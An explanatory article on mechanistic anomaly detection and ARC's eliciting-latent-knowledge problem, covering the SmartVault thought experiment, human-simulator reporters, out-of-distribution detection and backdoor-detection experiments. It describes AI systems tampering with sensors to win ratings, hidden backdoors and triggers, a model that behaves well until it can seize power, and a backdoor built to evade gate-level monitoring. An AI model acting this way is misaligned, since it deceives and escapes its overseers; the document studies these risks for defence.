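# Mechanistic anomaly detection as a way to elicit what a model knows

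## Background on eliciting what a model knows

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a family of methods for detecting when an AI model produces a familiar output through an unfamiliar internal process. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, proposed it as an approach to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a problem ARC had posed a year earlier. ELK is the problem of getting a model to report facts that its computation depends on but its users cannot observe. In the standard example, the fact is whether a diamond is still in its vault.

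### The vault

ARC set out the problem in a December 2021 report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond that robbers will try to steal. The building has many sensors and actuators that, in the right combination, can stop even a sophisticated robbery. The owner does not know which combinations work and can only watch the room through a camera, so the owner builds an AI system to run the actuators.

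The system's central component is a neural network called the predictor. Given what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, it forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. A search then tries many action sequences and picks one whose forecast looks good to people. (People cannot rate every forecast by hand, so another model learns to imitate their ratings.) Nobody has to understand the actions themselves. This makes the design attractive, because the search can find defences that no human would have thought of, but it is also the source of the design's problems.

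The ratings depend only on the picture. A plan that stops the robber and a plan that lets the robber leave a convincing fake on the pedestal produce the same picture, so they earn the same rating. The second plan is an example of sensor tampering, which means making the sensors show a good outcome that isn't real. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a lay account of the problem, uses the crudest version, in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond to the lens. Even an AI that could easily stop the theft might instead earn its reward by helping with the photograph.

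Whether the search settles on tampering depends on whether tampering or a real defence is easier to bring about. An appendix to the 2021 report gives figures, for another purpose, that show how large the difference can be. Suppose that over some range of action sequences the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of altering the camera feed to hide the theft. The diamond then appears safe about 2% of the time. Now take only the sequences that share an innocuous-looking feature, such as repeated access to one location in computer memory, which corrupts the neighbouring memory and eventually the camera. Among these, the predicted chance of tampering is 49%, while the chance of a real defence is still 1%, so the diamond appears safe about half the time. A search that ranks plans by how safe the diamond appears will favour these sequences, which look successful 25 times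 as often even though the diamond is no safer. A person reading the plan might well notice the memory access but would not know that it mattered.

More cameras help up to a point. If several cameras watch one another, tampering has to fool all of them at once, and guarding the diamond may again be easier than faking the footage. Christiano and colleagues favour such precautions but do not want to rely on them, because a complicated enough plan may defeat any fixed set of sensors. They also think it is bad to have to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from one's own security system. Mark Xu, one of the report's authors, described the extreme case in an interview with Daniel Filan (2023), in which a single surviving human has access to every sensor ever made and still cannot tell whether everyone else is dead.

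### The problem as ARC posed it

If tampering makes the camera keep showing the diamond after a robber has taken it, the predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its computation to forecast the image correctly. Otherwise it would forecast an empty pedestal. In a loose sense, then, the predictor "knows" about the tampering. This knowledge is latent because it affects the forecast without appearing in it.

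ARC asked for a training method that would bring this knowledge out. Given any model and the procedure that trains it, the method should produce a version that can also answer questions in ordinary language. The new version has to run about as fast as the original, do the original task about as well, and take a similar amount of computation to train. It must also never give an answer when it unambiguously knows a better one. In its report, ARC does not formally define "knows" but offers signs of it, chiefly that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact in question and that the model performs better as a result. ARC also considers only straightforward questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room, and leaves borderline cases aside.

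"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proceeds as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a situation in which it would fail. The situation has to be possible, but the breaker need not show that it is likely. Christiano and colleagues defend this standard by arguing that a method that works for systems of roughly human ability may break down soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another. A successful counterexample shows only that a method lacks a guarantee. The method may still work on the models people actually build, and Christiano and colleagues list several imperfect methods that they would use in practice. Christiano put the chance that a full worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

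### Two reporters with the same score

An obvious approach is to ask the predictor. Developers could attach a second output to it, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault, people can follow everything that happens, and any tampering is blatant, so the human labels would be correct. They would hope that a reporter that answers the easy questions correctly also answers the hard ones honestly.

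However, two very different reporters would get a perfect score in this training. The *direct translator* reports what the predictor knows, in human terms, while the *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after seeing the actions and camera images.

The report illustrates the difference with a predictor and a human who both reason with Bayes nets, diagrams in which each node stands for a fact and arrows point from it to the facts that depend on it. The predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The human has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's nodes and sets the human's node to match. The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, then works out what a human would infer from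 them.

| Situation | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the vault stops the robber in plain view | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Training: the robber tampers clumsily | No | "No" | "No" |
| Later use: tampering that no human could spot | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, which cannot be in the training data because the people writing the labels would get it wrong. Both make no errors on the rows that are in the data, so those rows give no basis for gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, to favor one over the other. If the labellers occasionally make mistakes, the human simulator copies them and scores higher than the direct translator. Attaching a human simulator to the vault leaves the original problem in place, because the search can still do well by fooling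 people.

One of several repairs that Christiano and colleagues try is to collect harder data. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of. The operator exploits one, while an observer checks three others and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong, as intended. But a reporter that imitates a human who checks all hundred weaknesses gets it right, and would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

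Another repair is to penalise complicated reporters, since looking up the diamond's position ought to be simpler than simulating a human mind. This is plausible for a small predictor. But if the predictor reasons about individual atoms, translating its knowledge into human terms becomes more complex as the predictor grows, while simulating the human does not. At some point the penalty favours the reporter that simulates the human.

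These arguments were informal, but Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since turned the central one into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using graphs that show which variables influence which others, including the model's answers and rewards. They replace the human simulator with a more general "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator believes. One encouraging result is that a model with enough capability and information gives honest answers exactly when it gives true ones, so rewarding true answers during training also rewards honesty.

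If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and a model can learn their pattern, then every model that scores as well as possible under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator is perfect in training but would make mistakes elsewhere, a method that doesn't favour any one of several equally capable models may still produce the evaluation simulator. The theorem gives no probability for this outcome, and it covers only methods that judge a model by its behaviour. A method that looks at how the model computes its answers could in principle favour one reporter over the other, and Friedl and colleagues suggest experiments with feedback based on a model's internals. Their setting makes the problem easier by assuming that the model and the humans divide the world into the same variables, whereas ARC regards the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core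 difficulty.

There is some evidence that models have knowledge to elicit. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) treats the gap between what models represent and what they say as an empirical question, and cites a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct. However, this finding does not show which of the two reporters ordinary training would produce.

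### From answers to reasons

The idea behind mechanistic anomaly detection comes from an appendix to the 2021 report, which discusses examining the "reasons" for consistency. For example, people expect that a diamond in the room after ten minutes will probably still be there after eleven. Both reporters give answers that fit this expectation, but the direct translator does so because the predictor's model of the world contains this regularity, while the human simulator does so because it searches for a story that fits the observations. If one could trace the reason, one could tell the two apart. Christiano and colleagues wrote that this was probably the approach they were most excited about, but that they had no good answer to what a reason is. Over the following year ARC turned almost entirely to this line of work, and in November 2022 Paul Christiano described the result, joint work with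 Mark Xu, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Their proposal is to check whether the diamond appears on camera for the same reason as in a trusted set of examples, where people are confident that nobody tampered with anything. This requires no reporter. If a different internal mechanism produces the output, the case is a mechanistic anomaly.

### Terms used in the experiments

Most detectors work from a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change with each input, so they carry information about how the network is handling that input.

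Many experiments use a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, an image classifier might answer "dog" for any photograph with a small yellow square in the corner and label all other photographs correctly. ARC recommended backdoors as a clean first test because the experimenter has installed the second mechanism and knows which inputs trigger it.

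A detector typically gives each input a score and flags those that score above some threshold. An acceptable case that gets flagged is a *false positive*. Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but usually produces more false positives, which makes it hard to compare two detectors at a single threshold. Researchers therefore often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

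Suppose a detector gives three anomalous inputs the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four normal inputs the scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are twelve ways to pair an anomalous input with a normal one. The input at 0.9 scores higher than all four normal inputs, and those at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than three. The anomalous input therefore scores higher in ten of the twelve pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.83. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector catches two of the three anomalies and raises one false alarm. Avoiding that false alarm would require a threshold of 0.7 or above, and the detector would then catch only one anomaly.

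The AUROC does not depend on how rare anomalies are. If one plan in 10,000 involves tampering, a detector that catches 90% of such plans and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about a hundred false alarms for each case of tampering it catches.

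## Comparing reasons instead of translating the model's concepts

A reporter has to translate the predictor's internal representation of the vault into human terms, which requires finding whatever in it corresponds to the word "diamond". Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to protect the diamond without finding that correspondence.

### Why translation is hard

Christiano and colleagues describe several ways in which a predictor could represent the world differently from a human. It might represent only atoms, while its users think about solid objects. Or it might work at a higher level than people do, forecasting events decades ahead from principles about how ideas spread that don't refer to any individual's beliefs. They doubt that the atoms case is likely and use it mainly for simple examples. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the predictor's internal terms are neither finer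 nor coarser than human ones and may not look like concepts at all. Large language models already look partly like this, since researchers recognise some of their internal computation but cannot make sense of much of the rest.

For the predictor that models the world as atoms, a direct translator would need a rule that picks out every arrangement of atoms that counts as the diamond sitting on its pedestal, and nobody can write that rule down. Christiano and colleagues concede that they cannot say precisely what the translation should do, or even why one should exist. Their intuition is that the human's model and the predictor's both forecast well because they correspond to the same reality, so it should be possible to translate between them by way of that reality. This intuition doesn't provide a method for finding the translation.

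### What takes the place of translation

The predictor's outputs are easier to work with than its internal state because they are camera images, which people can already read. Mechanistic anomaly detection starts from a *regularity* in these outputs, a pattern that needs an explanation. When the diamond appears to stay in the vault, millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, cameras at different angles show consistent views of it, and it looks almost the same from one frame to the next. Xu told Filan that this needs an explanation because pixels would never fall into such an arrangement by chance.

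ARC wants an explanation of why the predictor produces this pattern on these inputs that refers only to its weights and the inputs themselves. An explanation based on training, that developers trained the predictor to match real footage and real footage has this pattern, is equally true when the predictor correctly forecasts footage from a hacked camera, so it cannot separate the two cases.

The answer depends on the predictor. A simple predictor might treat objects, including the diamond, as basic things whose properties last over time. In a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation would involve light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. ARC does not expect anyone to prove from such a predictor's weights that a diamond present now will probably be present a minute later, but it hopes that something weaker than a proof will be enough.

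The vault's owner does not need to know which kind of predictor is running. The owner supplies a trusted set and a regularity stated in terms of the cameras. An automated procedure looks for an explanation of the regularity on the trusted set, and the mechanisms that account for nearly all of the regularity make up the *normal reason*. When the forecast for a new plan shows the diamond, a test checks whether the same mechanisms account for that forecast. The procedure and the test are both hard to build, but neither requires anyone to locate "diamond" inside the predictor.

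ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a smaller example. The game of life is a grid of cells, each either alive or dead, that changes step by step under fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Imagine scientists who don't know the rules and have only two sensors, 25 cells apart on a diagonal, that each fire when their cell is alive. Each sensor fires 0.1% of the time. If the sensors were independent, the first would fire and the second would fire exactly 100 steps later 0.0001% of the time. This actually happens 0.01% of the time, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that something travels between the sensors and call it a "glider", though they don't know what it consists of.

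They then train a model to reproduce the sensor readings and look inside the model for an explanation of the surplus. If the explanation is that a certain pattern often appears and nothing gets in its way, a program can check whether both happened in a new case. In this example, the scientists could also read the explanation and work out that a glider is five cells. ARC doesn't want to depend on that step, because it is unclear whether people could do the same for a model with trillions of parameters.

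People can ask whether a pattern has its usual cause even when their theory of that cause is wrong. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that miasma, or bad air, causes the flu. When ten guests at a party fall ill together, the pattern has a real cause, which these people can only call "miasma." If someone had poisoned the guests instead, the pattern would look the same but have a different cause. The worse the theory is, though, the less clear the line between usual and unusual causes becomes.

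### Stealing the diamond for the normal reason

To show that comparing reasons would catch a theft, ARC supposes that the normal reason is roughly that the cameras record light from an arrangement of atoms that hardly changes, so one frame looks like the next. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the footage still looks undisturbed. But the original arrangement of atoms is gone, and the frames match because the robber studied the diamond and built a fake that reflects light in the same way. If the robber tampers with the cameras instead, the normal reason fails at a different point, because the footage no longer comes from light in the room.

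A replica that matches the diamond atom for atom is harder to rule out. The arrangement of atoms is the same before and after the swap, so an explanation that stopped at "the arrangement did not change" would still apply. ARC's answer is to include why the arrangement lasts, which is that a diamond's atoms hold one another in place firmly enough to withstand small disturbances. That reason does not cover swapping the whole stone, an enormous disturbance that the arrangement survives only because someone engineered the replacement to match.

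ARC suspects that no robber could steal the diamond and still have it appear on camera for the normal reason. If some action did leave the normal reason intact, ARC would be willing to define that action as not stealing the diamond. Three examples cannot establish so general a claim, and defining theft this way risks making the claim trivially true. Christiano and colleagues made a broader argument a year earlier, about footage of people who appear safe and happy. The footage might not come from the camera at all, the people in it might be actors or automata, or tiny computers might be controlling some of their neurons. Any of these arrangements could produce almost any footage, so the footage looks ordinary only because someone deliberately made it look that way, which doesn't happen in the trusted set.

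This argument is about events in the world, but the detector examines the predictor, so the argument applies only if the predictor's computation also differs between the two histories. A crude predictor that had learned only that vault footage rarely changes would forecast a diamond using the same computation whether or not a robber had swapped it, and there would be no knowledge of the theft to elicit.

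Comparing reasons also gives clear answers when the concept itself is vague. Suppose someone replaces a chair at 7:05 with an identical-looking one, or replaces it one tiny piece at a time over the next minute. People could disagree about whether it is still the same chair, but it would be plainly false to say that it looks the same because nothing happened to it. Christiano and colleagues care only about catching that falsehood.

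### Is a perfect copy a strawberry?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, illustrates how hard it is to direct a very capable AI with the task of getting it to put a strawberry on a plate. ARC tried its approach on this task. In the training data, a certain shape, a red colour, a green stem, seeds and a particular flavour tend to occur together. An object with all these features counts as a strawberry only if every explanation that covers 99.9999% of this correlation also covers that object. An object therefore doesn't count if its features come from a mechanism too rare to be needed to explain the 99.9999%.

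| Object on the plate | Verdict | Why the strawberry-like features occur together |
|---|---|---|
| An imitation that a lab built to look and taste right | Not a strawberry | The lab aimed for them, using different physical properties |
| An atom-for-atom copy of a strawberry | Not a strawberry | A copying machine put the atoms in place |
| A berry grown from a genome that someone sequenced and synthesised | Not a strawberry | The genes work as usual, but the synthesis brought them together |
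| A strawberry that a robot picked in a field | Strawberry | They come from earlier strawberries, and nothing disturbed them |
| A field strawberry that broke in transit and that someone carefully rebuilt | Not a strawberry | The rebuilding restored them |

Some of these verdicts are conditional. The lab's imitation fails only if the scientists' tests are strict enough that very few fakes in the training data pass them. When robots have never picked strawberries before, the robot's strawberry passes only if the detector can separate why the features occur together from how this berry reached the plate. ARC would ideally count the rebuilt one as a strawberry exactly when the smashed one would have counted, and leaves that choice to people.

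ARC came to think that rejecting the atomic copy is exactly right, even though no test on the object itself could tell it from the original. It had at first considered the rejection a bug. ARC's analogy is that an AI asked to move a person should not kill them and build a perfect copy at the destination, even if it reasons that the atoms in a body are always changing anyway. Readers who think of a person as a pattern of information may accept the copy and so find the analogy unconvincing.

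A better argument does not depend on personal identity. ARC points out that whoever copied the atoms could have copied some parts of the strawberry and left out others. The red skin of a strawberry from a field is good evidence about its flavour because the two have a shared origin, but in a copy the link between them is only as reliable as the machine and the people who run it. An owner watching a vault through a camera has good reason to care about this difference, as does anyone else who can check a few features and must infer the rest.

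The strict verdict works against people who don't care where a thing came from. Someone who wants dessert would be happy with the regrown berry, whose genes do everything that strawberry genes normally do, so rejecting it is a false positive for them. A diamond's owner might object to having it swapped for an atom-perfect copy, which is still theft even though the owner can't measure any loss. Whether the strict verdict is right therefore depends on what the user wants. The diamond stands for human beings, and the case for the strict verdict is strongest for them.

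In 2021, Christiano and colleagues had been more cautious and declined to say whether a strawberry made from scratch was real, because it is unclear which arrangements of atoms should count. They instead asked why the object had its features, then why the plant it grew on had its features, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. On that view, "not a strawberry" is best read as "not produced in the usual way".

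### What a flag leaves out

A mechanistic anomaly detector only flags cases in which one chosen behaviour seems to have an unusual cause, whereas a working reporter could answer any straightforward question about what the predictor knows. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) use a model's internal features to flag anomalous training signals, which people can then investigate or discard. In the vault example, the search would discard any flagged plan, but the owner would not learn from the flag whether the plan involved a fake diamond, a hacked camera or a harmless new defence.

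This loss matters less when the goal is to protect the diamond. Christiano and colleagues mainly wanted to distinguish the ordinary history behind a picture from every other history. They would accept an AI that attributed an abnormal case to chance, since the true explanation might involve technology that no human understands. A forecast that passes the test is also useful for more than the diamond, because if everything on camera appears there for the normal reason, people can trust what they see of everything else in view.

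People would still learn nothing about events that leave no readable trace on the sensors. This matters for the larger plan in the same 2021 report, in which people choose between possible futures by asking an AI about them, including details such as whether someone missed a meal. A reporter could answer such questions as people asked them. With anomaly detection, people would need a suitable regularity and a trusted set for each subject they cared about.

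### Whether the translation problem comes back

A sceptic can reply that the approach has only moved the translation problem, because people still have to choose the regularity. "A diamond on camera" is a good choice only because they already know how diamonds look. A bad choice would build the wrong concept into the detector. For instance, if convincing fakes were common in the training data, fakery would become part of the normal reason. ARC also concedes that a single sensor would not be enough. The normal reason for one sensor's reading covers the whole chain of causes behind it, including whether a robber turned up, and the reading doesn't show which of those causes people care about.

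ARC replies that people have far more than one observation. The diamond shows up on several cameras and weighs down a pressure plate, and far fewer wrong concepts would fit all these relationships. The simplest version uses two sensors to locate a common cause.

The 2021 report suggests that a few facts might do much to match a human concept to a model's. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that models the world in terms of quarks and a person who can say only that a diamond is some configuration of quarks that is rare, occurs in the earth's mantle, and is hard and sparkly. If only one kind of configuration in the predictor fits this description, people can test the match against everything else they know about diamonds. They offered this as a way to make a reporter simpler, and saw that the description would also have to rule out the human simulator, which fits whatever people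 believe. Anomaly detection faces a similar problem with forgeries, since a good enough one satisfies every observation on the list. More observations make it clearer what people mean by "diamond", but the detector must still detect that the forgery satisfies them for a different reason.

That depends on what counts as the "same", and here the sceptic has the stronger case. Filan raised this difficulty with Xu using the example of someone learning chess. At a very general level the learner reasons as before, but in more detail the learner is thinking about things like tempo and position for the first time. A description general enough to count this as the same reasoning might also cover an AI that always behaves well until it can seize power and then seizes it. A very detailed description would make almost any new situation an anomaly. Choosing the right level of detail means deciding which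 differences matter, which is the sort of judgement translation was supposed to supply.

Filan raised a related worry about a detector meant to ignore how the AI came up with a plan and examine only how it judged the plan's results. In a single large network, someone would first have to find the boundary between the two, which may be as hard as finding the mechanisms themselves. Xu suggested feeding the chosen action to a separate predictor and leaving out the network that chose it. That requires the predictor to foresee consequences as well as the AI does, and Xu did not think this particular hope very plausible.

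Xu wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, but allows it to be in the room for any reason. Xu told Filan that the main risk was that this distinction might not make sense, and the question remains unsettled. In a 2026 overview of ARC's research, one of its researchers wrote that nobody had turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. Many colleagues remained optimistic, but the work was optional to ARC's plan and mostly a low priority. Appealing to many linked observations is a reasonable way to choose the regularity, but it leaves open what "same" means.

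### Explanations that nobody reads

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, also looks inside a model for the causes of its behaviour. Nanda (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives the field's core hypothesis as the idea that models learn algorithms humans can comprehend but have no incentive to make them legible. Researchers therefore have to make the algorithms legible themselves, whereas anomaly detection can use the causes of a model's behaviour without making them legible.

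Suppose an interpretability team studies the vault's predictor only on plans free of tampering. It works out which internal parts determine the forecast, labels them "position of the diamond", "lighting" and so on, and sets aside the parts that never make a difference on these plans. Then one of the parts it set aside determines the forecast for a new plan. The team can see that its account doesn't explain this forecast, even if nobody realises that the part represents a screen in front of the camera. It could have reached that conclusion without the labels, using only a map of which parts normally affect which others. Such a map might exist even for a predictor whose parts have no human names.

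Leaving out the labels also means that an anomaly detector does not have to settle what any neuron means, which is difficult. Christiano and colleagues note that a neuron that seems to represent "there is a diamond" might instead represent "a human thinks there is a diamond". If human concepts are very complicated functions of a model's internals, researchers can easily make up the structure they hope to find.

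Interpretability researchers have since lowered their aims. Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that he had given up hope of reverse-engineering models completely. The new goal was closer to picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps. For someone guarding a vault, the missing concept could be the one that represents tampering. An anomaly detector doesn't need that concept, because it flags anything outside the normal reason. For the same reason, it needs a nearly complete explanation of the trusted set, or it will flag ordinary cases too. ARC expected such explanations to be hard to find and saw a good chance that finding them would be impossible. After a detector flags a plan, people still have to decide whether it is a theft or a clever new lock, and a readable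 account of the mechanism would help them do so.

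## How this differs from detecting unusual inputs

Engineers used anomaly detection to find faulty objects, by looking for unusual ones, long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead looks for anything unusual in how a model processes an input, which can occur even when the input is ordinary.

### Distance from the average

Xu explained the older problem to Filan using the example of a factory that makes widgets. The staff cannot say what a bad widget is, but they know that the average widget is good. They measure every widget and hold back any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements.

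This rule treats each measurement separately, so it misses widgets that are unusual only in combination. Suppose longer widgets are nearly always heavier. A widget that is slightly long and slightly light passes the rule, although the factory hardly ever makes one like it. The *Mahalanobis distance* allows for this. For a list of measurements x, it is

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the list of averages and Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much each measurement varies and how each pair varies together. With only one measurement, d is the number of standard deviations from the average.

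If length and weight are each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the formula for a widget with length a and weight b becomes d² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19. A long, heavy widget at (2, 2) has d² = 0.8 / 0.19, so its distance is about 2.05. A long but light widget at (1, −1) has d² = 3.8 / 0.19 = 20, so its distance is about 4.47, although both its measurements are closer to the mean. If the measurements follow a bell curve, about 12% of widgets lie further out than the one at (2, 2), but only about one in 22,000 lies further out than the one at (1, −1).

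### Out-of-distribution detection

In machine learning, mechanistic anomaly detection is most similar to out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which tests whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. In a *covariate shift*, the inputs look different, as when a vision model trained on daytime images has to work at night, an example from the review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). In a *semantic shift*, new kinds of things appear, as when a classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to label an airplane. *COOkeD* (2025) follows a common convention in treating only semantic shifts as out-of-distribution, because a classifier should still recognise a familiar object in different light.

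Many OOD detectors measure either the uncertainty of a classifier's prediction or how far its internal features for an input lie from those for the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither measurement shows whether an input comes from a different distribution. They trained a small network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. A detector using Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because the network could classify its training images without learning features that distinguish dogs from cats.

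This is a failure for OOD detection, but a mechanistic anomaly detector might be right to pass the same images. If the network labels a dog "cat" by the same steps it uses for cats, its mechanism is normal even though its answer is wrong. Passing a mechanistic test therefore does not guarantee a correct output. The test is useful in the vault example only because a real diamond is normally part of the reason one appears on camera.

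### The formal task

In ARC's 2022 post, Christiano defines the task using a function f that runs the model on an input and returns a number measuring some property of the output, such as how strongly the forecast suggests that the diamond is safe. On a data set D, f varies around its mean, E[f]. Given a new input x*, the task is to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that account for the variation on D, and how much comes from new ones.

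Suppose f is the sum of two internal quantities, a and b. On D, a varies around a mean of 5 and b is always 0. A new input gives f(x*) = 9, 4 above the mean. If a is 9 and b is 0, then a, the usual mechanism, accounts for the whole difference. If a is 6 and b is 3, then a accounts for only 1 of the 4, and the rest comes from b, which contributed nothing on D. The output is the same in both cases, and 9 may be a common value on D. Real networks rarely split into a sum like this, so the hard part is saying what the "reasons" for an output are.

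*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) uses the term "mechanistic anomaly" in an unrelated sense, to mean a change in how the variables in a data set cause one another, with no AI model involved.

### Four kinds of case

An input can be usual or unusual, and the model can handle either kind normally or abnormally, which gives four combinations. Most of the examples here come from Xu's interview.

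| | Normal mechanism | Abnormal mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary input** | A model adds two numbers of a familiar size | A model that turns on its users at random, once in a trillion times, does so during a routine request |
| **Unusual input** | The model adds two numbers larger than any in training, using the same algorithm | A model trained on days 1 to 40 contains a check that makes it turn on its users from day 50, and day 50 arrives |

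A perfect detector of unusual inputs correctly passes the familiar sum and flags day 50. But it wrongly flags the larger sum, and it misses the random betrayal because the request is ordinary. A detector of unusual outputs passes both sums, but it catches the betrayals only if they look bad, and sensor tampering is dangerous because its results look good. An ideal mechanistic detector would get all four cases right.

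The false positive on the larger sum matters because such cases are common. *MAD Agenda*, a research plan, points out that many inputs in deployment differ somewhat from the training data, so flagging them all is unacceptable. Handling situations that are new but safe is a large problem even for a detector that looks only at mechanisms.

Novelty is a better guide when the inputs keep coming from the same source. Xu imagines a million trusted examples in which the model never does anything bad. A detector could then flag every internal event that never occurred in those examples, and Xu expects false positives on the order of one in a million. That rate seems too optimistic if there are many different rare events. If 10,000 of the million examples each contained an event found in no other, about 1% of later inputs would probably contain an event that the trusted examples lacked. Filan raised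 a similar objection, using the example of an AI journalist that has to report on a coup unlike anything in its first million stories.

### Why activations mix the two questions

Researchers often apply the Mahalanobis distance to a network's activations, or to quantities computed from them. Activations depend both on what the input contains and on what the model does with it. An unfamiliar name in a question changes them even if the model answers in its usual way. A large distance may therefore mean a new input, a new mechanism or both. It can also result from the overall size of the network's features. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) finds that this size varies strongly from image to image, even within a class, and that the variation makes the distance a worse guide to unusual inputs.

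A small distance is ambiguous too. In a layer with 4,096 activations that follow a bell curve, the squared distance of an ordinary input averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. If a backdoor shifts the activations by five standard deviations along one direction, it adds only about 25, which is easily lost in the normal variation. But if the activations hardly varied in that direction on the trusted set, even a slight change produces a very large distance, because the formula divides by the variance. This helps to catch a mechanism that was never active on trusted data, but an unfamiliar year in the date could also produce a large distance.

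Restricting the detector to the directions that matter would help. When Li and colleagues did this for image classifiers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis detectors rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the unusual images to choose the directions, and the best directions for one kind of unusual image worked poorly for others. The vault's owner can't choose directions this way, having no examples of tampering that humans cannot recognise.

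Even a detector that watches every step of a computation can miss a backdoor if it judges each step separately. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that Thomas Read found. The original function takes a string of random bits and outputs 1 when the last two are both 1. The backdoored version gives the same answers except on one string, where every bit but the last is 1. Read arranged the backdoored version's logic gates so that, on random strings, each possible combination of inputs reaches every gate at least one-eighth of the time. As a result, no gate receives an unusual combination of inputs on the string that triggers the backdoor.

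The same backdoored function has a simpler form in which one part checks whether every bit but the last is 1. That part switches on for about one in a billion random 31-bit strings, so the trigger is easy to notice. Whether the backdoor shows up therefore depends on how one divides the computation into parts.

### Testing for mechanism rather than novelty

A good test needs normal cases that are as unfamiliar as the anomalous ones. Johnston and colleagues found that an earlier test lacked such cases. Its language models had learned to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to use a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. The detector's trusted set contained only Alice prompts, so a detector could do well by flagging the unfamiliar name, regardless of which rule the model was using.

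*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) had already controlled for difficulty by using easy questions in the trusted set and hard ones for both Alice and Bob in the test. Johnston and colleagues added a control for names, with 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the last twelve of each kind, so every name in the test was new to the detector. With this control, a Mahalanobis detector on Mistral 7B did no better on any task except modular addition, and did much worse on many. This suggests that the earlier scores partly reflected unfamiliar names.

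On average, the detector did about as well when the two rules gave the same answer (an AUROC of 0.83) as when they gave different ones (0.79), so it was not simply reacting to wrong answers. But the models had seen all 32 names in training, so the detector may have detected a model's recognition of a Bob-like name rather than the reasoning that followed.

A stricter test would run the same inputs through a second copy of the model that never learned the backdoor. The trigger is equally unfamiliar to the detector in both cases, but only one copy has the backdoor. A detector that gives the trigger a high score in both copies is probably responding to the input being unusual, not to the backdoor.

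Results on unusual inputs are harder to interpret when nobody knows which mechanism the model used. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compared images by how similarly small changes to a network's weights affected its performance on them. Images with a backdoor trigger, images altered to fool the network and out-of-distribution images formed separate clusters, apart from normal images. This is encouraging because a measure of novelty alone would not necessarily separate different kinds of anomaly. Their method can also flag out-of-distribution images, but it is unclear whether it should, because those are false positives if the network handled them in its normal way.

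### Recognising a backdoor on arrival

A defender can look for a backdoor in a model *at rest*, without a suspicious input to examine. The Trojan Detection Challenge asked participants to decide whether a model had a backdoor or to construct an input that would trigger it. A defender can also check whether each input is triggering a backdoor as it arrives. ARC expected this second approach to be "radically easier".

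The main reason is that the defender no longer has to search for the trigger. A trigger of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 3 × 10²³ possibilities. When an input containing the trigger arrives, the hidden mechanism runs, and the defender can compare the model's activity on that input with its activity on trusted inputs.

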